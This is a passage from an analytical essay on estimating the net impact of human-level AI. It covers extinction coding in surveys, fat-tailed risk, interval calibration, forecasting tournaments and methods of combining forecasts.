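The models in the previous section suggest very different codes. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, unlimited consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, while extinction lowers it to 0. Extinction is then six times as bad as the best outcome is good, so its code would be −12 if the best outcome stays at +2. With extinction coded as −12, only the EETN group's mean is still positive.

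In Bostrom's simplest calculation, success adds 1,360 years to a person's life and extinction takes away 40. With that ratio, the code for extinction would be about −0.06, and every group's mean would be positive. The same answers from the 43 people in the PT-AI group therefore give a mean of −1.75 with Jones's values and +0.40 with Bostrom's.

These thresholds also depend on the format of the question. In the 2023 survey, the mean is zero when "extremely bad" is coded as −6.3. If we replace the 9% for "extremely bad" with the 16.2% from the separate question about extinction or disempowerment, and reduce the other four answers in proportion, that code becomes −3.2.

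Extinction may not be the worst possibility either. For people who care most about preventing suffering, a future full of suffering could be worse than one with nobody in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicts that an AI that took over the Earth would colonise the galaxy and would not necessarily care about the suffering of less powerful creatures. The essay leaves open whether this would cause more suffering than other futures.

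Even a small probability of such a future can change the sign of the average. Suppose one of the 18 percentage points that the PT-AI group assigned to "extremely bad" were for an outcome ten times as bad as extinction, coded as −20. The mean would fall from +0.05 to −0.13.

### Small effects, cancelling effects and ignorance

A net impact of about zero can mean that the effects are small, that large effects cancel out, or that nobody knows whether the result will be good or bad. The table gives a simple example of each.

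| Meaning of zero | Benefits | Harms | Net impact | Expected downside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small effects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large effects that cancel | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown sign | 100 or 0, equally likely | 0 or 100 | +100 or −100 | 50 |

If AI cured a disease that kills a million people a year, and new weapons killed a million other people a year, the net number of lives saved would be zero, but AI's effect would still be large. The expected downside doesn't distinguish this case from one where AI has little effect, because it measures only the net result. Showing the difference requires reporting the benefits and harms separately.

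An expected net impact of zero can be the average of two large outcomes, one good and one bad. The actual impact then won't be near zero, and good evidence could change the estimate a lot. If the two outcomes are +100 and −100, a study that raised the probability of the good one from 50% to 90% would raise the expected net impact from 0 to +80. Someone who expects only small effects would have much less reason to change their estimate.

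The survey answer "more or less neutral" could cover both small effects and large ones that cancel out, since the question asks about overall impact. Some respondents may also use it to mean "I don't know", because the scale has no such option. The PT-AI group's 23% for this answer is therefore not its probability that AI will have little effect.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that doubts about a model should make people more cautious if ruin is possible, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose AI's net impact follows a bell curve centred on zero. Raising the standard deviation from 4 to 6 leaves the mean at zero but raises the chance of −8 or worse from 2% to 9%. The chance of −20 or worse rises from about 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 2,300.

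Greater uncertainty makes very good outcomes more likely as well as very bad ones, so it doesn't by itself make the expected net impact negative. The argument for caution depends on the idea that nobody can recover from ruin, however good the other possibilities were.

### Intervals that include zero

A related mistake is common in statistics, where people take a "not statistically significant" result to mean that there is no effect. Researchers often use that label when the 95% interval for an effect includes zero. The data are then compatible with no effect, but also with the other values in the interval.

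Suppose a school tests an AI tutor and finds that scores rise by 3 points, with an interval from −5 to +11. The data fit a true effect of 6 points just as well as an effect of zero, because both are 3 points from the estimate, so the school can't conclude that the tutor doesn't work. If a much larger trial found an effect of 0, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.5, the school could reasonably conclude that the tutor makes little difference. That conclusion requires the whole interval to lie within a range that is too small to matter.

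Surveys of AI researchers contain examples of both readings. Zhang and colleagues compared the date by which researchers gave human-level machines a 50% chance. It was 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 among the researchers they newly contacted in 2019. They describe this non-significant difference as stability. Among 49 people who answered in both years, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. That change was not significant either, but they say the small sample is the likely reason.

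Sample size is the better explanation for a non-significant result. A shift of two years is small, but the lack of significance doesn't show that opinion was stable or that the 49 people kept the same view.

On the scale from −2 to +2, the expected impact of human-level machines was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if opinion had not changed. If the test was an ordinary two-sided one, the 95% interval for the change is roughly −0.01 to +0.15, so opinion may have stayed the same or improved by about twice the measured 0.07.

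A wide interval can also make a forecast look more successful than it was. The 2016 respondents' answers implied that 3.92 of the survey's AI milestones would be reached by January 2022, with an interval from 1 to 7. Two were reached, which Zhang and colleagues say is not statistically different from the forecast. Any number from 1 to 7 would have met the same standard.

A forecast of net impact gives another reason not to read zero as "no effect". The interval in the school trial is an estimate of a single true effect, and a larger trial would narrow it. The ±6.6 in the bell-curve forecast is a range of possible outcomes for the world. It includes zero because the outcome could be good or bad, but most of the outcomes in it are far from zero.

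### When the average depends on rare extremes

In the examples so far, the mean depends on outcomes with probabilities of at least 1%, but it can also depend on much rarer ones. Unlike a bell curve, which has thin tails, a distribution has fat (or heavy) tails if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they get more extreme.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for global warming, both chosen to give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming.

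| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 36% | 23% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |
| Mean warming | 2°C | 3°C |

Moderate warming is less likely under the fat-tailed distribution than under the thin-tailed one, but warming of 20°C or more is almost 400 times as likely. Warming that extreme has a probability of only 1.7% under the fat-tailed distribution, yet it accounts for nearly half of the mean. Under the thin-tailed distribution, it accounts for about 0.05% of the mean.

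This makes the mean hard to learn from experience. Someone who observed 50 planets drawn from the fat-tailed distribution would have a 42% chance of seeing none warm by 20°C. In that case, the average of the 50 would probably be too low, and the observer could not tell from the data.

### Weitzman's argument

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that fat tails are almost unavoidable when people know little about a possible catastrophe. Suppose changes in consumption follow a bell curve whose standard deviation people have to estimate from a limited number of observations. Their forecast must then average over many possible standard deviations, including some very large ones. The result resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin, because rare disasters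 hardly ever appear in the data.

The argument also assumes that people value an extra dollar less the more they consume. With γ at 2, someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level values an extra dollar 100 times as much as someone at today's level. In Weitzman's model, as disasters get worse, this value rises faster than their probability falls, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. He called this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce the danger even slightly.

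Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a lowest possible level of consumption, which depends on how much people value survival. He valued one person's life at 100 years' consumption and thought the figure for civilisation was probably much higher. The table shows how much consumption people should give up to eliminate a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, when γ is 2. The last row is his example, and the others use the same method.

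| Value of survival, in years of consumption | Utility of consuming c | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 − 1/c | 3% |
| 100 | 101 − 1/c | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 − 1/c | 83% |

In the last row, utility is 1,000 at today's consumption, and a 0.5% risk of losing it all lowers the expected value to 995. Consuming a sixth as much with no risk also gives 1,001 − 6 = 995, so people should be willing to give up five sixths of their consumption to avoid the risk. The top row uses Jones's formula. His figure is lower partly because he compares a year's consumption with one year of life instead of a whole life.

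Weitzman roughly estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He admitted that these estimates were "wildly uncertain". His list of comparable dangers includes pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems", though he thought climate change was the most serious.

He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth, so there is less room for a fat tail. By that standard, human-level AI is closer to climate change, since nobody has any record of its effects.

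### Replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) explains that the theorem requires either a very fat tail or a very steep rise in the value of an extra dollar as people become poorer. In both cases, that value must also rise without limit as consumption approaches zero.

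He considers the lack of a limit unrealistic. The theorem's assumptions would justify spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might wipe out all consumption, even if the chance of a collision were one in a trillion trillion.

Nordhaus also looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, especially in poor countries, but he concluded that the tail was not fat enough to give an infinite result at normal levels of risk aversion. The tail was fatter for falls of more than 70%. This is weak evidence about global catastrophes, because the rest of the world could still trade with these countries and send them aid, and because such a record could never include human extinction.

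Pindyck agrees that the value of an extra dollar must have a limit, and points out that with a limit, a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one. We can check this with his formulas, which assume that warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T. An extra dollar is then worth (1 + T)² times as much as today when γ is 2. The table shows the expected value of an extra dollar if that value stops rising at a given temperature.

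| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

The top row supports Pindyck, since the thin tail gives the higher value. But the fat-tail column also supports Weitzman, who had already argued that a limit only replaces infinity with a number that depends on the limit chosen. Moving the limit from 10°C to 100°C hardly changes the thin-tail result but makes the fat-tail result about five times as large, and nobody has evidence about how much people would value a dollar at such temperatures.

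In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman says that he cares more about this basic idea than about the mathematics he used to express it. He also notes that Nordhaus criticises a kind of utility function that his own climate models use. Both can be right, because the infinite result depends on unrealistic assumptions, but removing it doesn't make the finite answer reliable.

The five-point survey scale can't produce an infinite mean, because its worst answer is coded as a fixed number. But the mean still depends on which number is chosen, so the PT-AI group's mean can be +0.05 or −1.75.

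Nordhaus suggests a way to find out how much the tail matters, using earthquakes as an example. A city could first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then repeat the analysis for 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe building distance from the fault settles at about 100 metres, the city can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If the distance keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, the city can't safely ignore earthquakes below any cut-off.

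The same check works for an estimate of AI's net impact. A 1% chance of an outcome coded −20 lowers the mean by 0.2. If each successive outcome is a tenth as likely and three times as bad as the one before, the next two lower the mean by 0.06 and 0.018, and the total reduction approaches a limit just under 0.3. If each is instead ten times as bad, each lowers the mean by another 0.2, and the mean keeps falling as more outcomes are included.

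## Setting error bars and testing whether they are calibrated

Whether a rare outcome matters to the average depends on how likely it is. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but human-level AI has no past cases to count, so anyone estimating its net impact has to judge both the central estimate and how far the truth could be from it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested such judgements using questions with known answers, and have usually found that the ranges people give are much too narrow.

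### Setting an interval step by step

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes a commercial course that teaches people to set 90% intervals. The procedure below adapts the course's method to a quantity that can be positive or negative, with an imaginary forecaster as the example.

1. Fix the definition. She decides to estimate how human-level AI will change average human welfare over the following century, compared with a world where it never arrives. On her scale, 0 means no difference, −100 means that everyone dies at once, and +100 means that life is twice as good.
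2. Start with the extremes. The worst outcome she can imagine is −100 and the best is +300.
3. State the 5%, 50% and 95% points. She thinks there is a 5% chance of an outcome below −30, a 50% chance of one below +20, and a 95% chance of one below +120.
4. Compare each point with a bet at known odds. She can win $1,000 if the outcome is below −30, or $1,000 if a wheel with a 5% chance of winning stops in the right place. She prefers the bet on AI, so she must think an outcome below −30 is more than 5% likely. She lowers the point until she has no preference, which happens at −60. She then does the same for the other two points, using a coin toss for the median.
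5. List reasons for being wrong in both directions. The estimate could be too high because she has underestimated the chance of war, or too low because she has underestimated medical progress. She moves the points if a reason seems strong enough.
6. State the probability of net harm separately. She says 20%. Zero lies between her 5% point and her median, so any answer between 5% and 50% is consistent with them. If she had said 3% or 60%, she would have to change something.

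The course recommends starting with very wide ranges because people who start with narrow ones don't widen them enough. But there is some evidence against starting with the extremes. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes an experiment by Selvidge in which people gave 98% intervals. 8% of the true values fell outside the intervals when people chose the middle of the distribution first, compared with 16% when they chose the extremes first. A forecaster can allow for both findings by writing down the outer limits, then choosing the median, and leaving the 5% and 95% points until last.

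The bets in step 4 have to be imaginary, with a referee who already knows the answer and pays immediately. Nobody could spend the winnings from a real bet on extinction, so people would refuse it even if they thought extinction was likely.

If a forecaster gives extinction a probability of more than 5%, her 5% point, which is the lower end of her 90% interval, is −100, the bottom of the scale. It is the same whether she gives extinction 6% or 40%. The median researcher in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so many researchers' 90% intervals would start at or near −100. Forecasters should therefore state the probability of extinction as well as the interval.

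### When two intervals are better than one

A single interval works badly if the outcome depends mainly on one event, such as whether people keep control of AI. Suppose the forecaster gives an 85% chance that they will, and her 90% interval is from +10 to +50 if they do and from −90 to −50 if they don't. Assuming a bell curve in each scenario, her overall 90% interval runs from −75 to +49.

| | Two scenarios | One bell curve from −75 to +49 |
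|---|---|---|
| Mean | +15 | −13 |
| Probability of net harm | 16% | 64% |
| Probability of an outcome between −50 and +10 | 5% | 56% |

A reader who sees only the overall interval would probably assume something like the right-hand column. They would expect AI to be harmful, though the forecaster thinks it will probably be good, and they would expect an outcome in the middle, which she thinks is very unlikely.

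If she gives loss of control a 4% chance instead of 15%, the overall 90% interval runs from +2 to +50. The interval no longer includes this worst scenario, because its 4% probability falls within the 5% that the interval leaves out at the bottom.

Separate intervals are most useful when they hardly overlap. If two scenarios had intervals from +10 to +50 and from +15 to +55, combining them would lose very little. The scenarios also need clear definitions, since a world in which people partly lose control could otherwise fit either one.

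### How often stated intervals miss

In the best-known experiments, reported in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (draft 1969, online 2013), Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges for quantities such as the share of their fellow students who preferred bourbon to Scotch. One group gave 98% intervals, which should miss the true value 2% of the time but missed it 46% of the time. Another group's 99.8% intervals missed 40% of the time. A third group gave what they considered the minimum and maximum possible values, and 47% of the true values fell outside them.

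Later experiments had similar results. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that 20% to 50% of true values typically fell outside 98% intervals. In one of the experiments they reviewed, Brown gave 31 people historical data with each of 14 questions. For example, people saw eight years of consumer prices before estimating the figure for a few months later. Their 98% intervals still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, an interval from the lowest to the highest value in the data would have contained the true value.

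| Who set the intervals | Stated probability | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard business students | 98% | 54% |
| Harvard business students, more extreme limits | 99.8% | 60% |
| People with historical data | 98% | 58% |
| University students and IT professionals | 90% | about 40% |
| Weather forecasters, two experiments | 75% | 73% and 79% |

Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this kind of error overprecision and report that 90% intervals contain the answer less than half the time. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If the true distribution is a bell curve, a 90% interval that narrow contains the truth about 49% of the time.

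Errors of this size can change a conclusion about net harm. Suppose someone's 90% interval for net impact runs from +5 to +35. On a bell curve, that implies a 1.4% chance of net harm. If the interval is only 40% as wide as it should be, the correct interval runs from −17.5 to +57.5, and the chance of net harm is 19%.

Knowing more about a subject improves calibration less than one might expect. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, asked 92 students and 43 IT professionals about both the students' university and the IT industry, so each group was expert in one subject. On questions with percentages as answers, experts' 90% intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%. The experts' intervals were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Other students, asked to predict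 the results, expected experts' intervals to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

The weather forecasters in the table estimated the next day's high temperature. They make similar forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right. But experience with weather isn't always enough. In another experiment, where some questions were about conditions up to five days ahead, forecasters had many more misses than they should have.

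*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, argues that the evidence overstates people's overconfidence because people reasonably prefer informative answers to safe ones. For example, someone who expects to arrive for dinner at about 5:30 doesn't say "between 5 and 8". A commenter replied that this explains why people give narrow ranges in conversation, but not why they still do so when someone explicitly asks for a 90% range. The commenter is right about forecasts, because readers will take "90%" literally.

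Evidence also suggests that the error depends on the task. *Wide of the Mark* asked people about chance events with known probabilities and found that their distributions were too wide. The usual finding, that people's intervals are too narrow, may therefore not apply to every kind of uncertainty. But the probabilities of human-level AI's outcomes are unknown, so questions about them are more like the ones that produced the usual finding than like a game of chance.

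### What question format changes

Soll and Klayman report that people who choose between two possible answers are much less overconfident than people who set intervals. Small changes in how someone asks for an interval can also matter. In a study cited in Mandelkern's essay, people's 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a range directly and 57% of the time when they answered a separate question for each end.

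*Calibration of Probabilities* describes an experiment by Seaver and colleagues that compared two more formats. Some people gave values for fixed probabilities, such as the population that Canada had only a 1% chance of exceeding. Their 98% intervals missed the true value 34% of the time. Others gave probabilities for fixed values, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people. The intervals implied by their answers missed only 5% of the time. But each group had only seven to nine people, and the values shown to the second group may have hinted at the answer. In another small experiment, weather forecasters did better with fixed probabilities.

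Haran tested a third format in his dissertation. He divided the full range of possible answers into intervals and asked people to give each one a probability, totaling 100%. This produced higher hit rates than asking for a 90% interval or for the 5% and 95% points. The five-part survey question about AI's long-run impact has a similar format.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much question format can affect forecasts about AI. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asked the other half how likely it was to exist by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. The published forecast of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the two.

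In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their field had come while they had worked in it. If progress continues at the same rate, their answers imply a different estimate, with a median of 19 years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that framing alone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. An individual's interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because each respondent saw only one format. Since no one knows which format gives better forecasts of AI, someone estimating net impact should use both. In steps 3 and 6 of the procedure, they give the value at a fixed probability and then the probability of falling below a fixed value. A large disagreement between the two answers is a reason to widen the interval.

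### What training changes

Training reliably makes people's intervals wider. After Alpert and Raiffa showed two groups of students their results and urged them to spread out their extreme values, the share of misses fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times the 2% it should have been. Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000) also found that performance feedback reduced people's overconfidence.

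*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1978) found that one round of feedback produced almost all of the improvement in people's calibration, and that the improvement carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent. Practice on questions about city populations may therefore do little to improve forecasts of AI's impact.

Kelly and Mandel's results raise a more serious doubt. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the commercial course, using 20 interval questions and 20 true-or-false questions each time. The analysts' intervals were too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. But they were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made this worse. Improvement on one type of question was unrelated to improvement on the other.

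Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had taught analysts to be less confident, without making them better at judging what they knew. The course had warned them about overconfidence far more often than underconfidence, which is a good reason to list arguments in both directions in step 5. Most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

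Someone else could correct a forecaster's intervals instead, for example by multiplying their width by 2.5. The psychologist Jon Baron thinks no mathematical fix will work consistently, but that changing how people think about the question might help a lot (comment published in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, 2025). A fixed multiplier would make some people's intervals far too wide, and forecasters who expected the correction might narrow their intervals to cancel it.

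The correction matters most when an estimate combines many uncertain inputs. *Calibration of Probabilities* describes a criticism of a 1974 nuclear safety report that relied on 5% and 95% limits at each level of its analysis. If the limits at every level are too narrow, the errors don't cancel out. An estimate of AI's net impact that combines separate benefits, harms and probabilities has the same weakness.

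### Scoring an interval

Hit rates are a poor way to compare forecasters, because anyone can score perfectly by giving enormous intervals. A forecaster could even appear calibrated at 90% by giving nine intervals from minus a million to plus a million and a tenth so narrow that it is sure to miss.

The interval score avoids this by penalising both width and misses. For an interval from L to U with probability 1 − α, the score when the true value is x is:

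(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the nearest end, if x is outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the interval misses adds 20 points. Suppose one forecaster gives an interval from −2 to 4, another gives one from −8 to 8, and the true value is −5. The first interval is 6 units wide and misses by 3, so it scores 6 + (20 × 3) = 66. The second is 16 units wide and doesn't miss, so it scores 16.

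| True value | Score for −2 to 4 | Score for −8 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| −2.5 | 16 | 16 |
| −5 | 66 | 16 |
| −10 | 166 | 56 |

The narrow interval scores better if it contains the truth or misses by less than half a unit. If it misses by more, its score quickly becomes much worse.

This formula rewards people for giving their honest 5% and 95% points. Lowering the bottom of the interval by one unit always adds 1 to the score for width, but it removes 20 points of penalty if the truth is below the interval. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of the truth being below the interval is more than 1 in 20, so it is best to stop at the 5% point. The same reasoning applies at the top.

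The score depends on the unit, so it is only fair to compare forecasters who answered the same questions. The score also shouldn't be the only measure used to judge forecasters when the worst outcomes matter most, because one who gives extinction a 4% chance and one who gives it 0.01% could have identical 90% intervals, and so identical scores.

### How many resolved questions a test needs

A calibrated forecaster who gives twenty 90% intervals should expect 18 of them to contain the true value. Such a forecaster would get 14 or fewer about 1% of the time, so a score that low is strong evidence of overconfidence. Kelly and Mandel report that the course uses a similar standard, in which people who score below 14 are probably overconfident and calibrated people typically score 17 to 19.

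For each number of questions, the next table uses a cut-off that a calibrated forecaster would fall at or below about 1% of the time. The last two columns show how often overconfident forecasters would do so.

| Questions | Cut-off | Chance if intervals are really 90% | Chance if really 80% | Chance if really 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 hits | 0.9% | 6% | 50% |
| 10 | 6 hits | 1.3% | 12% | 83% |
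| 20 | 14 hits | 1.1% | 20% | 98% |
| 100 | 82 hits | 1.0% | 73% | Almost 100% |

A test of 20 questions is enough to detect the severe overconfidence that most experiments find. But among people whose "90%" intervals contain the truth 80% of the time, four out of five would pass it, and about a quarter would pass even with 100 questions.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If someone forecasts 20 AI benchmarks and progress is faster than expected, most of the intervals could miss for the same reason, and those misses would be closer to one mistake than to many separate ones.

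### Why net impact never resolves cleanly

The net impact of human-level AI is a single case that nobody will be able to score properly. People may one day see how well the world turned out with human-level AI, but they will never see how it would have turned out without it. They also have no agreed unit or date for the comparison.

Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about whether earlier estimates of extinction risk were right, and after extinction nobody would be left to check them. Suppose one forecaster gave extinction a 10% chance and another gave it 1%. Their probabilities of survival were then 90% and 99%, so survival would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1.

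A probability for a one-off event can express how strongly someone believes it will happen, and people already rely on such beliefs for policy decisions, such as whether to expect a country to keep to a nuclear agreement. This is the usual reply to people who think such probabilities are meaningless, a scepticism that *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) traces to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. A 10% chance of extinction is therefore a meaningful statement, but its accuracy can be tested only indirectly, through forecasts on other questions that do get answers.

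### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of this kind began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants made short-, medium- and long-term forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The tournament produced the median estimates Karger and colleagues report for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

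The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were almost equally accurate, so the results give little reason to trust one group's estimate of extinction more than the other's. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

The groups did differ on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

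| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results weren't independent, since faster progress in language models contributed to all of them. If they had been, superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and experts' about 1 in 500. If the results always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Both groups clearly underestimated progress, but this is weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent surprises would be.

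They made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. A rule such as "technology arrives sooner than forecasters expect" would have made their climate forecasts worse.

It would not have worked for the 2016 survey of AI researchers either, because by 2022 AI had reached fewer of the survey's milestones than the researchers had expected.

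Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. They would be much less useful for human-level AI, because the main question is whether it will break with past trends.

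The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and the probabilities they gave for long-term catastrophe. Thirty-eight questions covering three years are a limited test, and only some were about AI. Still, the result gives no reason to choose between 3% and 0.38% based on short-term accuracy.

### Forecasts of AI progress in 2026

In a more recent test, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel to forecast results on a METR benchmark. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

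The median forecast for the best result by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast with more than seven months left. For the experts' forecast to be right, the record could rise by only another 10% in that time.

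The medians the Forecasting Research Institute reported for this question aren't enough to test calibration. A forecaster with a median of 3.4 hours and a 90% interval from 2 to 12 could still be well calibrated. To find out, the institute would have to check how many forecasters' intervals contain the final result, and repeat this for many questions.

### Longer forecasts

Forecasts tend to get worse for more distant events. In a simulated production exercise that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, students' 98% intervals missed 7% of the time for events one day away, 24% for two days and 32% for three. The students knew less about later events but didn't widen their intervals enough.

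That experiment covered three days, but the net impact of human-level AI may take a century to become clear. Evidence on AI itself is thin because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, AGI forecasts have no resolved cases to calibrate against.

Changes in the forecasts give some idea of how uncertain they are. The survey date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Anyone who had taken the earlier agreement as a sign of precision would have set much too narrow an interval. A change in a forecast doesn't show that either version is right, but forecasters should allow for another change of that size.

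### From capabilities to welfare

Even an excellent record of forecasting AI benchmark scores would not show that someone can forecast AI's effect on welfare. Benchmark forecasts can be checked against published scores, but they don't cover who controls the systems, what people use them for or how governments respond, which also affect welfare. Two forecasters could correctly predict when AI will be able to design new viruses and still disagree about whether this will lead to more vaccines or more pandemics.

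Suppose net impact equals AI's capability multiplied by the average effect of each unit of capability. A forecaster knows that capability will be exactly 10, but her 90% interval for the effect per unit is −1 to +2. Her 90% interval for net impact is then −10 to +20. If she instead knew that capability would be 20, the interval would be −20 to +40. Knowing capability more precisely helps her estimate how large the impact could be, but not whether it will be good or bad.

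The economists surveyed by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues would also have narrowed their growth forecasts only slightly if they had known how quickly AI would progress.

Forecasts of wages, employment, life satisfaction or deaths from AI-related accidents would be a better test. The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, and one of them is about labour force participation in rich countries. Forecasters could score well on it and still be wrong about AI's contribution, because the participation rate doesn't show how much of a fall is due to AI and how much to ageing.

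Researchers can ask for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did, and treat the difference as AI's effect. But at most one of those scenarios will happen, so nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the others or the difference between scenarios.

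## Combining the estimates of people who disagree

Nobody will be able to check which forecasters were right about the net impact of human-level AI, so people who need an estimate often combine several. The method they use matters most when the forecasters disagree about whether the impact will be good or bad.

### An optimist and a pessimist

Suppose an optimist expects a net impact of +4 and a pessimist expects −4, and each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The optimist then gives net harm a probability of about 0.003%, and the pessimist gives it about 99.997%.

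Probability averaging takes the mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each possible outcome. The chance of net harm is then 50%, and the combined forecast has peaks at +4 and −4.

Quantile averaging instead averages the forecasters' 5% points, their medians, their 95% points and so on. The optimist's 5% point is +2.4 and the pessimist's is −5.6, so the combined 5% point is −1.6. The medians average 0 and the 95% points average +1.6. The result is a single bell curve centred on zero and no wider than either original.

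| | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.1 | 1 |
| 90% interval | −5.3 to +5.3 | −1.6 to +1.6 |
| Probability of net harm | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of an outcome between −1.6 and +1.6 | About 1% | 90% |
| Expected downside | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Quantile averaging puts 90% of the probability on a range that both forecasters consider almost impossible, and it makes the expected downside look five times smaller. Someone who sees only the mean and the probability of net harm would miss these differences, because both figures are the same in the two results.

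The variance of a probability average is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. Here that is 1 + 16 = 17, so nearly all of it comes from the disagreement. Quantile averaging leaves out the variance of the means. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows that the width of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters are. If the optimist expected +40 and the pessimist −40, the 90% interval would still be ±1.6.

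The choice between probability averaging and quantile averaging matters much less when people roughly agree. With means of +0.5 and −0.5, probability averaging would give a standard deviation of 1.1 and quantile averaging would give 1. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected growth forecasts for 2030 from economists, and disagreement made up only about 16% of the variance. If those forecasts were bell curves of equal width, quantile averaging would give a range only about 8% narrower than probability averaging.

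### When each method is defensible

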